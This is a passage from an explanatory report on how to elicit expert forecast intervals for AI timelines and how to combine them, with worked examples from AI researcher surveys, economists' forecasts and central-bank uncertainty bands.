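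Other evidence is less encouraging. Hu and Simmons (2023) found that giving a full distribution usually made people more overconfident when predicting sports games and other people's preferences, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. Soll and colleagues collected full histograms in their experiments, and people were still overconfident. Professional economists have filled in histograms for decades, and their histograms are still too narrow when they forecast growth two years ahead.

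The answers to histogram questions also depend on the ranges the organisers choose, as the US SPF's bin changes showed. This is a particular problem for AI timelines, because nobody knows whether five-year or twenty-year ranges would be more suitable. The choice is easier for a benchmark score, which must be between 0% and 100%.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares histograms with percentiles. Its 1,147 participants answered 36 forecasting questions both ways, by giving probabilities for five ranges and by giving five percentiles. Percentiles identified the more accurate forecasters more reliably and with fewer questions, but participants made more mistakes with them and seemed confused more often. Zhu and Ma (2024) recommend percentiles especially for finding talented forecasters. A format that ranks forecasters reliably may still not produce intervals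 of the right width, since all of the forecasters could be overconfident.

### Judging an interval instead of producing one

People judge intervals better than they produce them, even when the intervals are their own. Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained quantities such as the population of Spain. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the same people then gave their ranges only about a 50% chance of being right.

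Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned this into a procedure. Suppose an organiser wants an expert's 80% interval for when some AI capability will arrive. A computer proposes 2032 to 2045, and she gives it a 55% chance of containing the date. The computer then proposes a wider interval, perhaps 2030 to 2055. If she gives it 88%, the next is narrower, and so on until she answers 80%. Haran and colleagues report that intervals produced this way were less overprecise than ones people stated directly, but that people returned to their usual narrow ranges when they next used the ordinary format. A survey would therefore have to use the procedure every time.

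The four-step question does something similar on paper. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The analyst then widens or narrows the interval to match the desired probability. For example, an expert might give 8 years, 40 years and a best guess of 20, with 60% confidence, when the analyst wants an 80% interval. In a normal distribution, an 80% interval is 1.52 times as wide as a 60% one. Stretching both sides by that factor on a logarithmic scale gives an interval of about 5 to 57 years.

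*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested the four-step question on 79 epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists forecasting disease rates and animal populations. Their intervals, once stretched to 80% confidence, contained the truth 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much closer to 80% than the 39% or 57% in Soll and Klayman's experiment, which used different people and questions. These are also some of the few results from experts working in their own fields.

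### Why knowing one's ignorance isn't enough

Soll and colleagues considered three reasons why people's distributions might be too narrow: people might think the world varies less than it does, overrate their own knowledge, or know how ignorant they are but fail to widen their distributions. To separate these, they measured how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 when every range has the same probability to 1 when a single range has all of it. Comparison with real data, such as commuting times, pointed to the third reason.

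That finding helps explain why telling people to admit their ignorance only partly works. They may already admit it but not know how much wider to make their intervals.

An organiser could do this step for them. Suppose an expert thinks that, if AI progress follows her expected trend, a capability has an 80% chance of arriving between 10 and 40 years from now, with a median of 20. She also thinks, with 80% confidence, that her median could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. If the two uncertainties are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 2^√2, or about 2.7, so her 80% interval should run from about 7.5 to 53 years. This method follows from Soll and colleagues' explanation, but they did not test it, and an expert might also underestimate how wrong her median could be.

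### Practice and training

Feedback reduced overconfidence among Alpert and Raiffa's students, and training reduced it among the geopolitical forecasters, but neither eliminated it. The material from the tournament's hour of training is easy to reuse because Moore and colleagues published it, about 25 pages in all, in a supplement.

An hour is a lot to ask of ESPAI's respondents. LEAP could probably ask its experts for that long, since they already spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to Murphy and colleagues. The organisers could give new panelists twenty practice questions with known answers and show them how many of their intervals missed the correct answer.

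Practice questions on a mixture of AI, economic and climate topics would test the width of panelists' intervals better than questions on recent AI benchmarks alone. If all the questions were about benchmarks, most of the misses would be results above the interval, and panelists might learn to expect faster progress instead of giving wider intervals.

### Rewarding honest intervals

The interval score gives people a reason to state intervals of the right width. For a central interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, and an outcome y, the score is

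(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point of width adds 1 to the score and each point by which the interval misses y adds 10.

Suppose an expert believes that next year's best score on some benchmark is normally distributed around 55%, with an 80% chance of being between 40% and 70%. The table compares reporting that interval with reporting a narrower or wider one. The last column is the average score she should expect her forecast to get, given her belief.

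| Reported interval | Score if the outcome is 55% | Score if the outcome is 74% | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 62% | 14 | 134 | 54 |
| 40% to 70% | 30 | 70 | 41 |
| 25% to 85% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The narrow interval scores best if the outcome is 55%, but it misses so often and by so much that the honest interval has the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one percentage point always adds 1 to her penalty, but it also subtracts 10 if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore improves her expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%. This means she does best by setting the upper end at her 90th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the lower end at her 10th.

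The score only gives an expert a reason to report the interval she believes in. If she is overconfident, she will report an interval that is too narrow and score badly, and she will improve only if she learns from the result.

The score is also hard to use for distant dates. If an expert's 80% interval for AGI runs from 2034 to 2070 and AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, the organisers know only that it didn't arrive before her interval began. They may have to wait another thirty years to calculate her score, and a prize that far away is a weak incentive. If she gives AGI more than a 10% chance of never arriving, her interval is infinitely wide. Finite intervals can also be very wide. Of the ESPAI respondents who named years for FAOL, about 15% put their 90% date at least 500 years away, so an average score in years would mostly reflect that 15%.

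Organisers can instead score the probability an expert gives to a milestone by a nearby date, such as 2030. One option is the log score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An expert who gave 1% to something that happened scores 4.6, twice as bad as one who gave 10%. According to the documentation for scoringutils, a software package for evaluating forecasts, this score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. But it would take many such questions to show whether an expert is well calibrated, and good answers about 2030 don't guarantee good ones about 2060.

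### When a share was reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers wanted to reward accurate forecasts of whether AI progress by the end of 2030 will have been slow, moderate or rapid, a question with no objective answer. They described each scenario in detail. In the rapid one, for example, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then had to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The organisers can score these forecasts against the panel's votes.

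Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But a forecast that 23% of people will vote for something is not a 23% probability that it will happen. If p is an expert's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share she expects to choose it anyway if it doesn't, her expected share is

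pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a is 90%, and b is 20% because some panelists will always see progress as rapid. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then forecast a share of 36%. If she instead forecasts a share of 23%, that implies she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

It is unclear which question people answered. The instructions also asked them to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion. One superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Some panelists probably gave a probability and others a share, and nobody can tell which answers are which.

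After readers pointed out the problem in late 2025, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The organisers defended asking about the panel, saying that it let them reward accuracy and that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's.

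LEAP's 2026 AGI question kept that advantage without the ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The outcome is yes or no, so the answer has to be a probability.

Asking separately for the date also lets the distribution include the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles for the date were 2039 and 2065. Combined with the 80% probability of agreement before 2100, they imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a 60% chance by 2065, and a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100. The overall median is therefore around 2057, later than the experts' median date of 2050.

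### A question set for AGI

The questions below use LEAP's definition of AGI and would take perhaps fifteen minutes to answer. Most of the evidence for them comes from questions about facts and short-range forecasts, so it is uncertain how well they would work for dates decades away.

1. **"What is the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists?"** This separates whether from when, and it asks about an event instead of a share of votes.
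2. **"If that happens before 2100, which year is so early that there is only a 10% chance of it happening sooner?"** The next screen asks for a year so late that there is only a 10% chance of it happening afterwards, and the one after that for the middle year. Soll and Klayman's results support asking for the limits separately. Asking for them before the middle year follows the four-step question.
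3. **"What is the probability that it will have happened by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045?"** A random half of the panel should answer this before the second question. ESPAI's two formats gave very different dates, and asking each person both ways shows whether her own answers conflict. If they do, she should see both and decide which to change. The fixed years also make it possible to test her revisions in later rounds.
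4. **"If AGI arrives before 2100, how likely is it to arrive between the early and late years you gave?"** The answer should be 80%. If she gives a lower number, the computer proposes wider intervals until she reaches 80%, as Winman and colleagues did.
5. **"How far off could your middle year be if you are wrong about the trend in AI progress?"** This deals with the ignorance that Soll and colleagues found missing from people's distributions. It is the least tested of the six, so the organisers should keep the original answers as well as the revised ones.
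6. **"Give an 80% interval for each of these five quantities at the end of next year."** The organisers can reward these answers with the interval score and show her the results before the next round. The quantities should include some unrelated to AI benchmarks.

The organisers should also give a randomly chosen part of the panel a differently worded definition of AGI. That would show how far wording alone moves the dates, which can't be learned from any individual's interval. They should test every question on a few people first. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a LEAP question about AI tutoring from their analysis because so many people misunderstood it.

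If only five minutes are available, a survey should keep the first, second and fourth questions. The fourth is worth the extra time because it is the only one of the three that makes people reconsider an interval after stating it.

Whichever questions they choose, analysts should preserve the width of the intervals experts give. ESPAI's analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, but a gamma distribution can match only two of them exactly. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points barely changed the survey's combined forecast, but the choice of curve matters when checking whether an individual's interval was too narrow.

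## How to combine experts' distributions

A survey of hundreds of experts produces hundreds of distributions, but most readers see only one combined forecast. Analysts can combine the same distributions in several ways, and their choice of method can double the width of the combined forecast.

### Four rules and three experts

Suppose three experts forecast how many years away some AI capability is. Their distributions are normal, with means of 10, 20 and 30 years and a standard deviation of 5 years each.

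The most common rule is the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities at each date:

F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)]/n.

The three experts put the chance of arrival within ten years at 50%, 2.3% and almost zero, so the pooled chance is 17%. According to *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2022), the Philadelphia Fed and the ECB combine their panelists' histograms this way. ESPAI's published forecasts are also linear pools.

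Quantile averaging instead averages the experts' values at each probability. Their 10th percentiles are 3.6, 13.6 and 23.6 years, so the combined 10th percentile is 13.6 years. On a graph with years along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the linear pool averages the experts' curves vertically, while quantile averaging does so horizontally.

Analysts can also take the median of the experts' probabilities at each date. Taylor and Meng (2023) note in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve.

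The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together and takes the nth root.

| Rule | Chance within 10 years | Central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17% | 7.3 to 32.7 years |
| Quantile averaging | 2.3% | 13.6 to 26.4 years |
| Median | 2.3% | 13.6 to 26.4 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 15 to 25 years |

All four rules give a distribution centered at 20 years, but the pool's interval is about twice as wide as those of the next two. The geometric mean of odds gives a narrower interval than any of the three experts did.

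### Where the pool's extra width comes from

Drawing a value from the linear pool is like picking an expert at random and then drawing from her distribution. Let expert i have mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let m be the average of the means. If the draw comes from expert i, its expected squared distance from m is

vᵢ + (mᵢ − m)².

Averaging over the experts gives

variance of the pool = average stated variance + variance of the experts' means.

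The last term measures disagreement. In the example, the average stated variance is 25 and the variance of the means is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.7. The pool's variance is therefore 91.7 and its standard deviation is 9.6 years.

Quantile averaging does not produce a wider distribution when the experts' means are further apart. If their distributions are normal, the quantile average is also normal, and its standard deviation is the average of theirs, which here is 5. If the outer two experts had means of 5 and 35 years instead, the quantile average and the median would not change, but the pool's standard deviation would rise to 13.2.

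### When the extra width helps

Whether the pool should include disagreement depends on how overprecise the individual experts are. For any outcome, the average of the experts' squared errors equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance of their means. For example, if the capability takes 25 years, the three experts' squared errors are 225, 25 and 25, which average 91.7. Their average forecast of 20 years has a squared error of 25, and adding the variance of their means, 66.7, also gives 91.7.

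Let V be the average variance the experts state, D the variance of their means, and r their variance ratio, so that their squared errors average rV. The average forecast then has an expected squared error of rV − D, but the linear pool states a variance of V + D. The two are equal when

r = 1 + 2D/V.

If the experts are well calibrated (r = 1), the pool overstates the variance by 2D, as Knüppel and Krüger proved. Disagreement counts twice because it both makes the average forecast more accurate and widens the pool. Averaging the quantiles of equally wide normal distributions gives a variance of V, which is correct when r = 1 + D/V. The table shows the combined forecast's variance ratio when disagreement is half the average stated variance. A ratio below 1 means the distribution is too wide.

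| Individual experts' variance ratio | Linear pool's ratio | Quantile average's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

If the experts are calibrated, even the quantile average is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), using a different measure of accuracy, similarly concludes that quantile averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool but still not perfectly calibrated.

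The three experts with means of 10, 20 and 30 years cannot be well calibrated if they regularly disagree this much. Their squared errors average at least 66.7 whatever the outcome, and their stated variance is 25, so their variance ratio must be at least 2.7. The linear pool would have the right width if the ratio were 6.3.

The evidence from economic forecasts mostly favours quantile averaging. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared it with the linear pool on the US SPF's histograms for growth and inflation. The quantile average performed better whether the pool was underconfident or overconfident. Its advantage over an overconfident pool is surprising, because the quantile average is always narrower than the pool.

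They suggest that the quantile average can make up for this with a better shape. Taylor and Meng illustrate the difference with two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart. The linear pool has two peaks, whereas the quantile average has a single peak in the middle. If each expert holds part of the evidence, the truth probably lies between them, and the single peak describes it better. If they believe in rival theories and only one can be right, the two peaks are better. Disagreement about AI timelines could be of either kind.

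Knüppel and Krüger tested a centred linear pool, which centres every distribution on the average of their means before pooling, so that disagreement doesn't add to the variance. They combined two forecasts of US inflation between 1976 and 2018, one from a purely statistical model and one built from the US SPF's point forecasts and their past errors. One quarter ahead, the centred pool and the ordinary linear pool did about equally well. At horizons of two to five quarters, the centred pool scored better in all eight comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant, though small. Both forecasts already overstated their uncertainty, so adding disagreement to the variance was bound to make the combined forecast worse. A model that estimates its variance from past errors is less likely than a person to be overprecise.

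Experts' judgements give the opposite result. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for 580 quantities in their own fields whose true values were known. Only 26% of the experts passed a test of calibration at the 5% level. The quantile average failed the same test in 28 of the 49 studies, and the linear pool failed in two. The studies averaged about twelve test questions each, so passing did not prove good calibration. The pool was also much less informative. On a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness, the two rules averaged almost the same, 0.15 for the pool and 0.14 for the quantile average.

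Evidence from other fields is just as mixed. Taylor and Meng cite three studies of electricity prices. The linear pool was more accurate in two of them, and quantile averaging was more accurate in the third. For wave heights, the two methods were about equally accurate. Taylor and Meng propose averaging the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and choosing the angle that would have worked best in the past. We can't choose an angle this way for AI timelines, because almost none of the forecasts have resolved.

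Disagreement is also a poor guide to when errors will be large. Knüppel and Krüger proved that disagreement is uncorrelated with the combined forecast's squared error if forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal and the analyst weights the forecasts to minimise squared error. A linear pool can therefore have the right width on average but be too wide when experts disagree and too narrow when they agree.

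### Combining probabilities for a single event

For a yes-or-no question, each expert gives one probability, and the main choice is between averaging the probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The average probability is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

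That sensitivity is useful if the second expert has good reason to say 0.1%. If she is merely overconfident, her error can move the combined estimate a long way. An answer of one in a billion would lower the geometric mean of odds to about 0.001%, almost ruling out the event despite her colleague's 10%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average when someone doesn't know which expert to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%.

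Some analysts go further and extremise the combined probability, pushing it towards 0 or 1, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and three experts with entirely separate evidence each conclude that it is 70% likely. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen all of it would multiply them by 7/3 three times, giving 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of the three forecasts is only 70%, but raising its odds to the power of 3 gives 93%.

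Random mistakes are another reason to extremise an average. If nine experts say 99% and the tenth types 1% by accident, the average is 89%. When the correct average would be near 0% or 100%, mistakes can move it much further towards the middle than away from it. The median largely avoids this problem.

But if the three experts all read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right answer is still 70%. Over many such events, extremising to 93% would earn a worse average log score than always answering 50% (0.84 compared with 0.69, where lower is better). Extremising also magnifies overconfidence. If each expert said 70% but had separate evidence that justified only 60%, the right combined answer would be 77%, not 93%.

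Pushing probabilities away from 50% can even move them in the wrong direction. Suppose a type of event happens 5% of the time, and three experts with separate evidence each give one such event a 20% chance. Each has found reasons to think it unusually likely, and their combined evidence implies a probability of about 85%. Pushing the 20% away from 50% by cubing its odds gives 1.5%. Probabilities should be pushed away from the base rate instead, but AI milestones have no agreed base rate.

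Extremising is therefore best suited to panels whose members know different things, state their probabilities cautiously, and have enough resolved questions for an analyst to estimate the parameter a. AI experts forecasting a distant milestone meet none of these conditions very well. They see many of the same model releases and benchmark results, and their long-range forecasts are more likely to be overconfident than cautious. Extremising every point on a combined timeline would also narrow it by making both early and late arrival less likely.

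### What changed when Adamczewski reanalysed ESPAI

Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves, then averaged the probabilities at each date, separately for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski made three changes that affect the numbers. He combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving the two definitions equal weight, used the median instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points.

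His results can't be compared directly with the published HLMI forecast, because he changed both the question and the rule for combining distributions. The third row of the table helps separate the effects of these changes. It gives a rough estimate, interpolated from the published dates, of what the original averaging would have produced if it had included both definitions.

| Answers and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
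|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, linear pool | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both, linear pool (estimated) | about 2037 | about 2080 | after 2116 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The later 50% year comes from combining the definitions, which moves it from 2047 to about 2080. Taking the median then makes it slightly earlier. This agrees with Adamczewski's finding that his method gave nearly the same 50% years as the published one when he kept the definitions separate.

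The range is narrower because of the median. Including FAOL delays the 20% date by about six years, and taking the median delays it by about eleven more. The 80% date for a linear pool of both definitions must be later than 2116, because FAOL reaches only 50% in that year and the average would be 75% even if HLMI were certain by then. Taking the median instead gives an 80% date of 2103.

The median gives a narrower range than the mean because it ignores how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. For FAOL by 2040, most respondents give very low probabilities, but a few high ones raise the mean. For FAOL by 2500, most respondents are nearly certain, but a minority of doubters lower the mean. For 2080 and 2100, answers form one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so a small change in the size of the clusters could move the median a long way.

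Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median partly because the alternatives failed. Averaging years doesn't work when a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents who named years for FAOL, the mean 50% date was 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away. The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the combined probability zero. Capping extreme answers avoids this, but the result depends heavily on the cap. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matches the linear pool.

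He is more confident about combining the definitions. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers mostly saw the earlier forecast. Combining the two forecasts prevents this but hides how much the answer depends on the question's wording.

Replacing the gamma curves made little difference, even though more than 15% of them fitted extremely poorly. Grace and colleagues had chosen each curve by minimising squared errors in probability, which treats a gap between 90% and 95% like one between 50% and 55%. Adamczewski also tried a better criterion for fitting the curves and several other families of curves. These changes had equally small effects, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

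ESPAI's charts also have a 95% band around the combined curve, which shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of researchers. It is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. The analysts calculated the band by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the respondents and recomputing the mean. About 850 respondents gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, and the middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%. With that spread and sample size, the mean's margin of error is only about 2 percentage points. Grace and colleagues point out that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more.

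Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of individual forecasts. That range runs from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of this spread comes from differences in wording, but the shading shows much better how far researchers disagree.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

The variance formula can also show how much of a pool's width comes from disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 121 economists and AI experts for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of several economic quantities in 2030 and 2050. Respondents also estimated the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, defined as AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and forecast the same quantities assuming it happened.

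The table below gives results for annual GDP growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. Standard deviations are in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures using the formulas above.

| Forecast | Pool's standard deviation | Share of variance from disagreement | Standard deviation without disagreement | Individual variance ratio at which the pool is right |
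|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 1.50 | 16% | 1.38 | 1.4 |
| Growth, 2050 | 2.24 | 27% | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| Participation, 2030 | 3.97 | 14% | 3.68 | 1.3 |
| Participation, 2050 | 6.85 | 52% | 4.75 | 3.2 |

For 2030, most of the pool's variance comes from the uncertainty that individual experts state, so removing disagreement would narrow the pool by less than a tenth. Disagreement would also do little to offset overprecision. If these experts had a variance ratio of 3 for growth in 2030, in the middle of the range Del Negro found for economists one to two years ahead, the pool's ratio would still be 2.4, and its 80% interval would contain about 59% of outcomes.

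For participation in 2050, by contrast, disagreement accounts for over half the variance. The share was 62% among the AI experts alone, compared with 26% among superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues also divided disagreement into two parts. For growth in 2050, 26% of the total variance came from different forecasts for the same pace of AI progress, and only 0.3% came from different probabilities of rapid progress. They conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. The 0.3% is so small partly because the median expert expects similar growth after rapid progress (4.0%) and moderate progress (3.0%), so even large disagreements about the probability of each add little variance. They also left out some answers, including 22% of the AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2030.

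The same calculation can be done roughly for ESPAI. For respondents who named years for HLMI, the typical stated variance was about 0.81 in the logarithm of the number of years. The middle 70% of their 50% dates were between 7 and 50 years away, which implies a variance across respondents of about 0.90 on the same scale. Disagreement therefore makes up about half of the pool's variance, and the pool would have the right width if individual researchers had a variance ratio of about 3.2.

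That is almost the same as the ratio of 3.1 in Clements's data for growth forecasts two years ahead. If AI researchers are as overprecise about the next few decades as economists are about the next two years, ESPAI's linear pool is about the right width, but if they are more overprecise, it is still too narrow. A linear pool is therefore a better starting point than the median for decades-long timelines, because the median discards disagreement that probably makes up for some of the uncertainty that individuals omit. For forecasts a year or less ahead, where experts may already state enough uncertainty, the median or the quantile average could be better.

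### Errors that every expert shares

Disagreement can make up only for errors that differ between experts. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, whatever the weights, as when economists all missed the same recession. The variance of the experts' means does not include that error either, because it moves all the forecasts together. If the shared error is typically 10 years and the personal errors 5, a large panel's average forecast has an expected squared error of at least 100, but disagreement adds only 25 to the pool's variance. If each expert also states a variance of 25, the pool's total is 50, half of what it should be.

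Switching between the four rules doesn't correct an error that all the experts share, because each rule gives a probability between the lowest and highest that any expert gave. If everyone's probability for 2030 is too low, the combined one is too low as well. Extremising can go outside that range, but if the experts are all wrong in the same direction, it may move the forecast further from the truth. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts are more accurate. If experts move towards one another's dates after reading the last survey, the next linear pool will be narrower even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

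## Adjusting distributions from past errors

Records of past forecasts show how large experts' shared errors tend to be. Several central banks use such records to set their uncertainty bands, instead of asking forecasters how sure they are.

### How the Federal Reserve sets its bands

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes its participants' economic projections four times a year. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, explain how the Federal Reserve calculates the uncertainty around them:

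1. Collect past forecasts from six sources: the FOMC, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House, the Blue Chip survey and the US SPF.
2. Group the forecasts by the quarter in which they came out and by how many years ahead they looked.
3. Compare the forecasts for the past 20 calendar years with the outcomes. For GDP, the outcome is the latest official figure, adjusted for changes in definition that forecasters could not have expected.
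4. Calculate each source's root-mean-square error at each horizon, and average these across the sources.
5. Add this average to the median FOMC projection, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the band.

If the errors are normal and unbiased, the band should contain 68% of outcomes, which the Federal Reserve describes as about 70%.

Reifschneider and Tulip doubt that asking policymakers for their own probabilities would work better, because psychologists find overconfidence even among experts and people who have been warned about it. A band based on past errors doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. The Federal Reserve uses other forecasters' errors because the FOMC's own record is too short. The FOMC's projections once extended at most a year and a half ahead, and it has changed its measure of inflation several times. The six sources have been similarly accurate, so the others' errors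 are a reasonable substitute.

The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gives these average errors, in percentage points, for summer forecasts of the years 2005 to 2024:

| Forecast | Same year | Next year | Year after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
| Unemployment | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer-price inflation | ±1.0 | ±1.7 | ±1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ±0.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.3 |

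In June 2025 the median projection for growth in 2027 was 1.8%, so the band ran from −0.4% to 4.0%. The participants' projections were all between 0.6% and 2.5%. Using their disagreement to measure uncertainty would have produced a much narrower band.

Even 20 years is a small sample. Inflation is unlikely to be easier to forecast two years ahead than one, so the smaller error in the last column is probably due to chance. The width of the bands also depends on how crises are treated. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, the ECB leaves out errors larger than two standard deviations, which makes its bands narrower and less likely to cover outcomes in another crisis.

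FOMC participants rate current uncertainty as higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past 20 years, which lets them signal when the past is a poor guide. In 71 rounds from October 2007 to June 2025, the participants who rated uncertainty about growth as lower never outnumbered those who rated it as higher, though uncertainty was probably below average at some point in those almost 18 years.

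Any fault in the central forecast also affects the bands. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, point out that the FOMC's median projections of inflation two and three years ahead are almost always close to its official 2% target. They also argue that its inflation forecasts have been less accurate than the private sector's. If so, bands based partly on other forecasters' errors are too narrow for the FOMC.

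The Fed may stop publishing these projections. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection and began a review of the Fed's communications, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. The Federal Reserve (2026) still published projections in September.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

In the mid-1990s, the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which shade the likely range around a central forecast. The shaded area widens with the horizon. The Bank based the initial width on its past errors, and its Monetary Policy Committee then used judgement to adjust the width and sometimes to make one side wider than the other. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a 2012 analysis by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that casts doubt on the accuracy of the judgements about lopsided risks.

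In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended dropping the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could communicate more directly, and received little public attention. He also recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and that its staff regularly examine large forecast errors.

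The Bank of England has since changed what its central forecast means. The forecast used to be the committee's best collective judgement and is now a projection that most members accept as a reasonable baseline (Bank of England, *Forecast Evaluation Report*, 2026). In April 2026, the Bank replaced the single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty about the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the scenario with the lowest inflation, the rate peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year.

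Scenarios can show what might go wrong better than a shaded band can. But nobody can later check whether the Bank was overconfident unless it gives each scenario a probability.

The evaluation of past errors is more useful for calibration. Over the past decade the Bank's forecasts were at least as accurate as the alternatives its staff tested, including simple statistical models and outside forecasters. But it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015, and after 2022 its medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts from mid-2021, and the staff attribute about half of that miss to later rises in energy prices. A correction might have reduced a bias that lasted a decade, as the one in the unemployment forecasts did, while the energy shock is a reason for wider bands.

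### Estimating a shift and a widening factor

The Federal Reserve ignores stated uncertainty altogether. An analyst with a survey of distributions can instead keep what the experts said and correct it, separately for each horizon. For each past forecast, she first calculates

z = (outcome − centre)/stated standard deviation.

The shift, k, is the average of z. The widening factor, w, is the square root of the average of (z − k)². If a new forecast has centre m and standard deviation s, and q is its value at some probability, the corrected value is

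m + ks + w(q − m).

Suppose a survey's growth forecasts for two years ahead always had a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors in eight unrelated years were 0.5, −3.0, 1.0, 2.0, −0.5, 1.5, −1.0 and 1.5. The shift is 0.25 and the widening factor is 1.56. If the new forecast is 2%, the 80% interval changes from 0.7–3.3% to about 0.3–4.2%. Leaving out the one recession year, which had the −3.0 error, gives a shift of 0.71 and a widening factor of 1.03, so the survey looks too pessimistic rather than overprecise.

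The analyst has to test the correction on forecasts she didn't use to estimate it. She could estimate it from outcomes known by the end of 2015, apply it to forecasts made in 2016, then move forward a year and repeat. She should hold out whole years, because forecasters in the same year share most of their errors. She should compare interval scores as well as coverage, since anyone can raise coverage by widening every interval.

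Shifts often fail this test. Croushore's corrections to US profit forecasts and Eva and Winkler's to inflation forecasts made the errors larger, because the biases changed. A widening factor has a better chance, because it doesn't have to predict the direction of the next error. Suppose an analyst widens normal distributions as if the variance ratio were 3. If the true ratio is r, the expected log score changes by

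½ ln 3 − r/3,

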